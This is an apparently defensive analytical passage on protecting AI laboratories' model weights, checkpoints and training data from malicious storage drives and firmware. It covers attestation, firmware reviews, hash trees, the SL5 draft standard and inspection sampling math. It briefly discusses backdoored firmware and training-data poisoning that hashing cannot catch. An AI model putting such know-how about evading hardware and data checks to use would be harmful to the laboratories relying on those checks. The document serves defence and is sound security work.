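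Caliptra, a project hosted by the industry group CHIPS Alliance, ties a device's identity to its code (CHIPS Alliance, 2024). It derives the keys that sign attestations from a secret unique to each chip and from the measured code, so altering the code changes the keys. The second version of the specification extends the design to SSDs, hard disks and management controllers. It also provides for signatures on firmware from both the manufacturer and the device's owner.

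A drive that checks only the maker's signature accepts any update the maker releases, including one the maker was pressured into creating for a single customer. Requiring the owner's signature as well would be a considerable improvement, because the owner could hold back an update until someone had examined it.

In most self-encrypting drives, the firmware handles the encryption keys, which is how the Radboud researchers got at the data. The L.O.C.K. extension, specified by CHIPS Alliance (2025), moves the keys into Caliptra. The drive's firmware can request that a key be loaded into the encryption circuit but cannot read it. The designers assumed an attacker with a state's resources, who might intercept a drive during delivery or steal the key the maker uses to sign firmware. They also wanted cloud companies to be able to trust a drive's erase function, because many now destroy old drives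 instead of reselling them.

Like other drive encryption, L.O.C.K. mainly protects data after a drive is stolen or thrown away. An attacker who has the drive can still make the data unavailable. Google and Microsoft have committed to using L.O.C.K. in storage products, but this commitment covers future purchases and does little for drives now in service.

Some drives besides Solidigm's already offer attestation. Seagate's *Supply Chain Assurance Project* describes firmware attestation on its Exos hard disks, which the company contributed to a NIST project on checking equipment. StorageReview's *KIOXIA CM10 Is Its First PCIe 6.0 Enterprise SSD* lists SPDM attestation among the features of a new Kioxia drive, which selected customers were testing in 2026. A laboratory that buys current data-centre drives can therefore ask for attestation, but older or cheaper drives may lack it.

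### A valid signature on harmful firmware

**A signature shows who issued the firmware but doesn't show that it is harmless.** If a maker adds a backdoor, willingly or under government orders, it can sign the firmware with its usual key. The drive then accepts the firmware, measures it correctly and sends an accurate attestation. The server checks the hash against the maker's own list and finds a match.

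Genuine firmware can also contain ordinary flaws. Intel (2021) disclosed that the firmware of some of its data-centre SSDs wrote information into a log file where a privileged user might read it. Intel rated the flaw as high severity. Attestation would not have revealed it, because the affected drives were running Intel's genuine firmware.

Stronger designs often also depend on trusting the manufacturer. Dhar and colleagues, from Huawei and ETH Zürich, built a system that protects customers' data even from the cloud company that runs the data centre. Their modified SSDs were 16% to 20% slower on average. But they trust the manufacturer of each protected device and exclude hardware implants and denial of service from their analysis. Their design is therefore better suited to customers who distrust the cloud company than to buyers of imported drives, who may have more reason to distrust the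 manufacturer.

Even so, signatures and attestation limit who can carry out an attack. An outsider who breaks into a server or intercepts a shipment can no longer simply install altered firmware, as the Equation Group did, but also needs the maker's signing key, a flaw in the checks or help from inside the company. Publishing the expected hashes also makes it harder for a maker to give one customer special firmware, because that firmware's hash would not match the public list.

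### What outside reviewers can add

An outside reviewer can examine the signed code. The Open Compute Project (OCP), in which large data-centre operators and their suppliers agree on hardware designs, started a programme for this, called S.A.F.E., in 2023. One approved reviewer examines the firmware on behalf of many customers, much as the centre in Banbury did for British phone companies. Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* says the programme should reduce duplicate audits and overcome manufacturers' reluctance to share source code.

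Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, explain how NCC Group, a security company, carries out these reviews. The manufacturer provides design documents, circuit diagrams, source code and access to its engineers. The reviewers first work out who might attack the device and how. They then work at up to three levels, each of which includes the ones before:

- Scope 1 covers flaws that could compromise a single component.
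- Scope 2 covers the way components interact. In one device, NCC Group found an unclear boundary between the main system and a new protected area, which meant that one could be used to attack the other.
- Scope 3 covers physical attacks. The reviewers disturbed one device's main chip with the aim of skipping its firmware checks and soon showed that such an attack was plausible.

The manufacturer fixes what it can, then the reviewers test again and issue a short public report if the manufacturer asks for one. The programme has no pass or fail grade. A manufacturer that dislikes the result can keep it private, but then it cannot claim an endorsement. Reviewers can refuse to issue a report if the manufacturer withheld too much information.

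Few drives are publicly known to have been through the process. Microsoft mentions that the South Korean company SK hynix published a short report on its PE9010 SSD. In 2026, Virtium advertised a small boot drive as the first of its kind to be "formally certified" under S.A.F.E., which is misleading because the programme has no pass mark. A buyer should read the report itself to see which level the reviewers reached and which problems remain open.

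An endorsement covers one firmware version on one product. For the next version, reviewers concentrate on what has changed. Attestation becomes more useful here because the buyer can use it to confirm that its drives run the version the reviewers examined.

This works only if the reviewed source code matches the firmware on sale, which the British examiners could not confirm for most of Huawei's products. With a reproducible build, in which the same code and tools always produce an identical file, a reviewer could compare the firmware's hash with the maker's published value. The server could then compare that value with the drive's attestation. As in the Huawei reviews, the comparison could still miss a backdoor in the build tools.

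Outsiders can run analysis tools on an open circuit design, which they can't do on a proprietary controller. SemiWiki reports that the company Caspia ran its tool on Caliptra's design, which has more than 300,000 lines of code, and identified 10 critical items and over 50 high-priority findings. Caspia had an interest in reporting many problems, and a tool's warnings are not all exploitable flaws. Anyone who wants to know whether a finished chip follows the open design still has to inspect the chip, and faces the same difficulties as the Bochum researchers.

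### Owner-controlled code in a drive

SxSSD, a research design that Dafoe and Chen published in August 2026, gives the owner some control over the code in a drive. It separates basic flash operations, which stay fixed, from the rules for using them. An authorised administrator can install new rules without replacing the firmware.

The administrator's commands pass through the server's operating system, which malware may control. Each command therefore carries a counter that must always increase and a code calculated with a secret key that the operating system does not have. If malware changes a command, the code no longer matches, and if it resends an old one, the counter is too low. Malware can still block commands, so the administrator can request an attestation that a given set of rules is installed and active. In tests, the attestation took about a quarter of a millisecond.

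Dafoe and Chen made their code public and tested it in an SSD emulator. Writes took 3.74% longer on average than with the emulator's standard firmware. The rules for an ordinary drive took 543 lines of code, and recovery from ransomware took 533 more. An owner could realistically have code of that length examined line by line.

A suspicious buyer would still have to trust the fixed part underneath and the keys the manufacturer installed. A dishonest manufacturer could make the drive attest that it follows the owner's rules while ignoring them. SxSSD could reduce the amount of code an owner must trust without seeing, if the manufacturer also opened the fixed part to reviewers.

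The design has another gap that applies to attestation in general. Dafoe and Chen note that if several people are allowed to change a drive's rules, one of them could change the rules and restore the originals before the next attestation. Nobody would see the change, because each report describes the drive only at the moment the report was produced.

### Evidence from the power cable

All these checks rely on what the drive reports about itself, whereas measuring its power use does not. Alves and colleagues cite 2021 research on this method by Brown and colleagues, *Detecting firmware modification on solid state drives via current draw analysis*. A processor draws slightly different amounts of current when it runs different instructions, so an examiner can give a drive a fixed series of tasks, record the current and compare the recording with one from a drive known to be sound.

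The method requires no source code or cooperation from the manufacturer, and an attacker cannot easily hide the power that firmware uses. It seems best suited to checking drives on delivery, when a few altered during shipping would stand out from the rest.

Like other comparisons between units, comparing power recordings cannot reveal a backdoor that every drive contains. A backdoor set to activate on a certain date may run so little extra code beforehand that its power use can't be distinguished from ordinary variation. SSDs also reorganise their data at times set by their own firmware, which would make recordings differ even between uncompromised drives.

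### Encrypting data before the drive receives it

The other approach is to encrypt data so that the drive cannot read it or change it unnoticed. The server encrypts each piece of data before sending it to storage and keeps the key elsewhere. To detect changes, it needs authenticated encryption, which also produces a short tag for each piece. When the server reads a piece back, it uses the key to check the tag. A drive without the key cannot make a valid tag for changed data.

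The tag should also cover the file's name and the piece's position, or a drive could swap two valid pieces. SxSSD protects its confidential commands similarly, by including the command type in the calculation.

Ordinary disk encryption on a server usually does less than this. It commonly uses XTS-AES, a method whose rules NIST (2026) revised in September. XTS-AES keeps the encrypted data exactly as long as the original, which is convenient for a disk but leaves no room for a tag. If a drive altered a block of encrypted weights, the server would decrypt the block to meaningless numbers and get no warning. An owner who relies on disk encryption therefore needs a separate check for alteration.

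Encryption speed should rarely be an obstacle. When Lablup's cluster saved a checkpoint, each server wrote a little over one gigabyte per second, and a few processor cores can usually encrypt data that fast. However, storage appliances save space by compressing data and removing duplicates, and neither works on encrypted data, so the server has to compress the data before encrypting it. If the owner loses the keys, the data can't be recovered.

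The server's memory holds the keys and the unencrypted data, and an NVMe drive fetches its commands directly from that memory. The operator therefore also has to turn on the memory protection that NVIDIA recommended as a defense against Eclypsium's attack.

Boot drives are harder to protect this way because a server has to load its first software before it can obtain any keys to decrypt it. The server can instead check the software's signature, or load the software over the network from a machine the owner trusts more.

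### A hash tree for a one-terabyte checkpoint

Authenticated encryption doesn't stop a drive from returning an old piece of data with its old tag, because both are still valid. If a run saves its checkpoint under the same file name every two hours, a malicious drive could return last week's version after a failure. The engineers would lose a week of training, perhaps without understanding why. The drive could also mix old and new pieces, which could damage the model in less obvious ways.

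An owner can detect this with hashes of the current version. Suppose a checkpoint takes up one terabyte and the server divides it into pieces of 4 mebibytes:

10¹² bytes ÷ 4,194,304 bytes ≈ 238,000 pieces

238,000 pieces × 32 bytes per hash ≈ 7.6 megabytes

The server could store this whole list somewhere safe, but with a hash tree it only has to protect one hash. The server joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives about 119,000 new hashes. It repeats this until one is left, which takes 18 levels because the list's length is between 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) and 2¹⁸ (about 262,000). The hash at the top depends on every byte of the checkpoint.

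The tree can stay on the suspect drive as long as the server keeps the current top value elsewhere. To check one piece, the server hashes it and combines the result with one neighbouring hash from each level, 18 in all, or 576 bytes. If the final result equals the top value, the piece is unchanged and current. An altered or outdated piece would give a different result, and no known method can find substitute neighbouring hashes that would make it match.

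For Lablup's 523 checkpoints of 1.3 terabytes each, complete lists of hashes would take up about 5.2 gigabytes, but the top values less than 17 kilobytes. An owner could copy the top values to several machines from different manufacturers, or print them.

The top value has to be the latest one. If it were stored on the same drive as the checkpoint, the drive could return old versions of the checkpoint, tree and top value that all matched.

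The size of the pieces matters more for training data. A sequence of 4,096 tokens takes up 16 kibibytes at four bytes per token. To check one such sequence, the server would have to read a piece 256 times as large. Smaller pieces avoid this but need more hashes. With pieces of 4 kibibytes, a terabyte of data would need almost eight gigabytes of hashes. It is usually easier to read large pieces, check them and shuffle the sequences in memory.

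The server must use the same copy of the data that it checked. If it checked a file and then read it from the drive again for training, a malicious drive could return the correct data the first time and altered data the second.

### What still gets through

| What a malicious drive does | Authenticated encryption | Hash tree with its current top value elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the data | Prevents it | Does not prevent it |
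| Changes a piece | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| Returns an old but valid piece | Misses it | Reveals it |
| Deletes data or refuses to return it | Cannot prevent it | Cannot prevent it |
| Responds slowly | Cannot prevent it | Cannot prevent it |
| Returns data that someone poisoned earlier | Misses it | Misses it |

An owner who wants to keep data secret and detect old versions needs both methods. With both in place, a malicious drive can do little except sabotage. It can still record how much data the server writes and when, which might reveal a model's size and the pace of training, but not the weights.

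The owner needs another copy on equipment that does not share the same firmware, in case a drive deletes data. If a piece of data fails its check, the server can discard it and fetch a good one from that copy. A failed check does not prove an attack, because drives also corrupt data by accident. Deliberate delay is harder to deal with, because a slightly slow drive looks much like one that is wearing out, and one slow device can hold up thousands of accelerators. Operators can monitor response times and replace slow drives whatever the cause.

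**Data poisoned before the server first hashes it will pass every later hash check.** A matching hash shows only that a document has not changed since the server calculated the hash. If an attacker published 250 poisoned pages and a crawler collected them, the encryption and the hash tree would protect those pages along with the rest.

Text is collected, filtered, deduplicated and converted into tokens, and it passes through storage after each step. If the owner hashes only the finished training set, a malicious storage appliance could alter the text at any earlier stage and the hash would not reveal the change. The owner should therefore hash the data when it first arrives and have each stage check its input and hash its output before writing it to storage. If the software produces the same output each time, engineers can also repeat a stage on another manufacturer's equipment and compare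 the results.

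## The SL5 draft standard for AI laboratories

A laboratory that encrypts its data and checks its drives' firmware still has to decide which suppliers to accept and how many drives to examine. In March 2026, a group working with leading AI companies published the draft SL5 standard for protecting AI models against the most capable governments. The draft has detailed requirements for AI accelerators but none written specifically for drives.

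### RAND's five security levels

The name SL5, short for Security Level 5, comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) on how someone might steal a leading model's weights. The researchers interviewed more than 30 specialists and listed 38 kinds of attack. They divided attackers into five groups by resources and skill, then described the security needed against each.

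| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main expectation for hardware or suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Modern devices with a root of trust |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | A review of suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Suppliers about as secure as the laboratory |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in most of their ordinary operations | Source-code audits of all hardware in use |
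| SL5 | The most capable states in most of their top-priority operations | Hardware made internally or by an extremely reliable source |

Each level includes the ones below it. RAND concluded that no organisation could reach SL5 in 2024, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

The specialists largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the highest. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The levels therefore summarize divided expert opinion, and nobody has tested them against real attackers. They also address only the theft of weights, so they do not cover a storage backdoor that alters training data or stops a training run.

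### The draft and the attacker it assumes

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) present version 0.1 of the task force's standard. They consulted AI laboratories, data-centre operators, chip providers and government specialists. The people they thank include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, and Rob Joyce, who said, while an NSA official, that investigators had found nothing to support Bloomberg's first Supermicro story. They note that these contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole document.

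The draft standard assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge. They spend years on the operation and have up to $1 billion and a state's existing access to networks and suppliers. Zaddach and colleagues needed about ten person-months to build their unstable hard-disk backdoor, which is less than a day's work for 1,000 people.

The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft gives a laboratory six months to activate the protections once it decides it needs them, while *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group's page, gives a target of three to six months. Version 0.1 focuses on buildings, hardware and staff because laboratories must plan these years ahead.

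The draft is broader than RAND's report. Its goal is to keep models, research and training inputs secret, unaltered and available, so it covers all three effects of a storage backdoor.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft as an addition to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. They reproduce selected controls and add guidance for AI laboratories. For most questions about suppliers, they refer readers to NIST SP 800-161, a 2022 document on supply-chain risk that was updated in 2024.

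### The supply-chain controls applied to drives

Fourteen of the draft's controls concern purchasing and the supply chain. Ten mainly require the laboratory to apply SP 800-161, and the other four contain requirements written for accelerators. The added guidance does not mention drives or storage controllers, so a laboratory would have to decide for itself whether they count as critical components.

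The first supply-chain control calls for varied suppliers, where feasible, so that one company's failure or compromise does not stop all work. Storage drives from different brands can still share a flaw. Crucial's MX300 and SanDisk's X600, for example, used the same Marvell controller, which had a flaw in its startup code. A laboratory that wants independent copies of its checkpoints should compare the drives' controllers and firmware as well as their brands.

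**Duties passed to subcontractors** are meant to extend security requirements beyond the company that signs the contract. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to investigate even fourth- and fifth-party suppliers. For a storage server, these might include the drive maker, the controller's designer and the factory that made the chip. A contract helps only if the laboratory can identify these suppliers, and some drive makers keep their components secret.

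The control on **tests before acceptance** is much more specific, but only for accelerators. The laboratory should test a sample to confirm that:

- the server cannot read the accelerator's protected memory
- attestation produces valid proofs
- the accelerator rejects unsigned firmware.

The draft does not set a sample size. The underlying NIST control covers any component and applies before an update, so a laboratory could use it to require tests of new drive firmware. The last two accelerator tests would also suit drives, but neither would expose a backdoor in firmware that the manufacturer had signed.

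**Supplier reviews** should be continuous and use the same criteria for every company, including security, quality and trustworthiness. NIST's explanation of the control adds foreign ownership and influence to the criteria. Repeated reviews could have alerted Initio's customers to its sale to a Chinese company, which a single review before the sale would have missed. A related control calls for an inventory of suppliers, ranked by how much depends on each.

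The requirements for **tamper protection** again concern accelerators. Data must be unencrypted while an accelerator computes with it, so the draft requires protection wherever readable data exists. It suggests that a chip might erase its secrets when it detects tampering. The draft also calls for chip makers to guard against tampering during design and manufacture, since a factory backdoor could bypass every other protection. A drive that holds only encrypted data needs these defences less.

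Critical hardware should undergo **physical inspection** before use and periodically afterwards. The suggested methods are X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests, which are better at finding added or substituted parts than altered firmware or small changes inside a chip. NIST also recommends an inspection when the packaging, specifications, factory or seller changes. This would help a laboratory buying drives from an unfamiliar broker during a shortage.

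The draft relies on lists of approved bidders and manufacturers to check for counterfeits. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, describes such lists as one tool among many. They can keep out fake drives from unknown sellers, but not genuine drives from an approved maker that has been pressured into adding a backdoor. The draft also mentions the US government's Trusted Foundry programme for obtaining chips from vetted makers, which private companies can use only if they work for the government.

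**Custom development** is for critical parts that no supplier can provide at an acceptable risk. The laboratory should keep the source code, build scripts and tests so it can maintain the part itself. Few laboratories could design a storage controller, but writing or commissioning drive firmware is more realistic. The owner-installed rules in Dafoe and Chen's experimental SSD took only a few hundred lines of code. The laboratory would still need a manufacturer willing to accept its firmware, and would have to trust the chip that runs it.

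The controls form a reasonable checklist, but those that refer to SP 800-161 give an auditor little to measure. Two laboratories could both claim to inspect critical hardware even if one examined every drive and the other examined none. The next version could fix this by naming storage controllers as critical components and setting a required probability that an inspection sample will include a tampered controller if any are present.

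### How many drives to test

Suppose a laboratory receives 10,000 drives and an attacker has tampered with ten of them. If the laboratory picks 100 at random and checks them with a perfect test, the sample will contain 0.1 tampered drives on average, so the test will usually find nothing.

Let N be the number of drives delivered, K the number tampered with and n the number tested. The probability that the sample contains at least one tampered drive is:

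P = 1 − C(N − K, n) ÷ C(N, n)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is therefore the share of all possible samples that contain only sound drives. When K is small, a simpler formula gives almost the same answer:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)ᴷ

For the 100 drives, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. To reach 95%, the laboratory would need:

n ≈ 10,000 × (1 − 0.05¹ᐟ¹⁰) ≈ 2,590 drives

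That is more than a quarter of the delivery. If the attacker had tampered with 1,000 drives, a random sample of 29 would be enough. Sampling therefore works well only when many units have been altered.

Real tests also miss things. If a test detects a tampered drive with probability s, and its misses are independent, the chance of finding at least one becomes:

P ≈ 1 − (1 − s × n/N)ᴷ

| Drives tested | Perfect test | Test that catches half | Test that catches one in five |
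|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 2,600 | 95% | 75% | 41% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.9% | 89% |

If the test catches half of the tampered drives, the laboratory would need to examine about 5,200 drives to reach 95%. If it catches fewer than about 26% of them, the laboratory could not reach 95% even by examining every drive.

The assumption that misses are independent is optimistic. If all ten drives contain the same well-hidden backdoor, a test that misses it in one will probably miss it in all ten. Examining more drives with the same test would then add very little, and the laboratory would do better to add a different test.

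False alarms also take up time, because somebody has to investigate each one. If a test wrongly flags 1% of untampered drives, a sample of 2,600 drives would produce about 26 false alarms and contain an average of 2.6 tampered drives.

These figures depend on the laboratory choosing the sample itself, because a supplier that picks the test units could send clean ones. Tests that destroy the drive are unsuitable for a sample this large. The laboratory could run automated checks such as attestation on all 10,000 drives and keep expensive examinations for a small random sample and any drives that look unusual.

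Finding one tampered drive gives the laboratory a reason to stop the installation and a specific change to look for in the remaining drives, though it does not identify the other nine.

### When a bad drive gets through

The draft's network design protects against some malicious drives that pass inspection. Models and research stay on a network with no outside connections. The laboratory keeps the weights in separate Weight Enclaves within that network, each in a single building, where only approved and signed software can run. A malicious drive there cannot contact its maker over the internet, and a remote intruder cannot easily send it commands.

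Hardware at the edge of each enclave also limits how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify the limit because it depends on the size of the model. For SL4, RAND suggests that outgoing data should not exceed, for example, 5% of the weights' size per year. For the 204 gigabytes of weights in Lablup's model, that would be about 10 gigabytes a year, or an average of 2.6 kilobits per second. At that rate, stealing all the weights would take 20 years.

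A fixed limit can be much weaker. One of RAND's designs for SL5 allows up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network, subject to strict review. At that rate, Lablup's weights could leave in about four months, although a model of several terabytes would take years. Both reports assume that the weights are far larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. Bandwidth limits also do little to protect small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report, notes that someone can pass on some research ideas in a brief conversation.

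The draft requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted physical media, which brings portable storage back into the system. It does not specify who should encrypt the data. It sets a certification level for devices that encrypt traffic between buildings but leaves other encryption to existing government frameworks. Given the failures the Radboud audit found, a laboratory should encrypt the weights before writing them to a portable drive and send the keys separately.

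Encrypted data paths would protect data even from a compromised server. In the proposed design, data stays encrypted from its origin until it reaches the accelerator. The accelerator blocks the server's access to part of its own memory, then decrypts the data there and computes with it. It encrypts the results before letting the server read that memory again. The drive, the storage network and the server's management controller would handle only encrypted data.

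Laboratories cannot yet buy all of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators still depends on protections in the server's main processor, and that commercial designs are not meant to stop physical attacks. Chip makers need years to add such features. The design also requires more trust in the accelerator's maker, because the accelerators accept only firmware that the maker has signed.

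An encrypted path would not stop a malicious drive from returning an old checkpoint. The draft requires checks for changes during transmission, but its added guidance includes no specific check for outdated copies in storage, so the laboratory would have to add one.

Training data is exposed before it enters the protected path. The draft requires all outside data to wait in a physically separate staging area while software screens it for poisoning and other attacks on AI systems. People then review some or all of the data that the software flags. According to the draft, current methods cannot reliably detect these attacks when the attacker is skilled. The laboratory would also need to hash the approved data, or a malicious storage appliance in the staging area could alter it undetected after the check.

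### Cost, speed and the choice of supplier

The draft contains no cost estimate. If a useful examination took one hour per drive, testing 2,600 drives would take one person about 65 working weeks, which a large laboratory could afford. Finding a test that works in an hour is harder, since examining a single chip with an electron microscope takes far more effort.

Isolation would disrupt everyday work more. A laboratory with an isolated network could not get the kind of remote help that Lablup had from its storage supplier. Under the draft, a visiting technician would need a constant escort with the highest internal clearance, and the laboratory would have to log everything the technician did. At SL5, RAND would forbid staff to connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to fix a critical production problem.

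Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across several sites could become impractical. They speculate that some forms of training might work with daily deliveries of data on physical media. They also ask whether two encryption devices from different suppliers, connected in series, could make long-distance connections safe enough.

Supplier rules can also conflict. RAND would accept hardware at SL5 only from inside the organisation or from an extremely reliable source, while the draft calls for several suppliers where feasible. Perhaps very few companies can satisfy both, especially during a memory shortage. A sensible compromise would be to apply the strictest rules to accelerators, controllers and firmware, and allow more choice of supplier for flash chips that hold only encrypted data.

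Inspecting drives is a weak main defence against an attacker with $1 billion. The attacker could tamper with a few units or compromise the manufacturer, and the laboratory's samples would probably reveal neither. Encryption and independent hashes deserve priority because they protect against theft and alteration however many drives are bad. Inspection is still useful because it can catch cheaper attacks and makes capable attackers work harder. Full isolation makes sense mainly for models that a government would try very hard to steal, and the draft lets each laboratory decide which of its models qualify.

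Critics of SL5 have argued in online discussions that no commercial laboratory would accept its isolation and supplier limits, and that companies would adopt weaker substitutes and call them equivalent. Others reply that military organisations already do engineering work on isolated networks. The draft does not rule out weaker substitutes, because a laboratory's own security chief would certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. Britain's supervision of Huawei's test centre would be a stronger model.

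The standard still appears to be at version 0.1. A web copy from the SL5 Task Force (2026), apparently a working copy, is marked as updated on 4 June. It lists 43 controls, the same number as the March draft.

### Data centres that rival states could both trust

Trusting a supplier is even harder when two rival governments have to use the same equipment, as could happen under an international agreement on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which a country declares what its data centres have computed and an inspector repeats part of the work to check the declaration. The inspector would need the country's code and data, which the country would not want to reveal.

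Scher and Thiergart therefore propose a mutually trusted data centre, which all parties believe is secure enough not to leak this information. They call such infrastructure "a tall order" and want work on it to start early. Thiergart also leads the SL5 Task Force, so the two projects share some ideas. But SL5 protects one laboratory from outsiders, while the parties sharing a data centre would also have to guard against each other.

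*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests building small clusters that both sides could physically secure. It also proposes tamper-resistant server enclosures and open designs for security circuits. It calls untrusted suppliers a severe problem for security features built into AI chips, and one of its unsolved research tasks is to check whether a scanned chip matches its published design.

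Storage would raise the same problem. Chinese inspectors might distrust an American drive because of the NSA's history with drive firmware, and American inspectors would distrust a Chinese one. A compromised drive could leak the code being checked or alter the data so that an honest country appeared to have cheated.

This is easier with a small cluster. If it needed only 100 drives, both sides could examine every one instead of a sample. They could buy extra drives, let each side choose some at random for destructive tests, and keep the rest under joint guard. Each side could also keep its own hashes of the declared data to check whether a drive had returned it unchanged. These steps would not prove that the drives were free of backdoors, but they would prevent an altered file from being accepted as evidence of cheating. To prevent leaks, the two governments could agree that no drive would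 leave the building intact.
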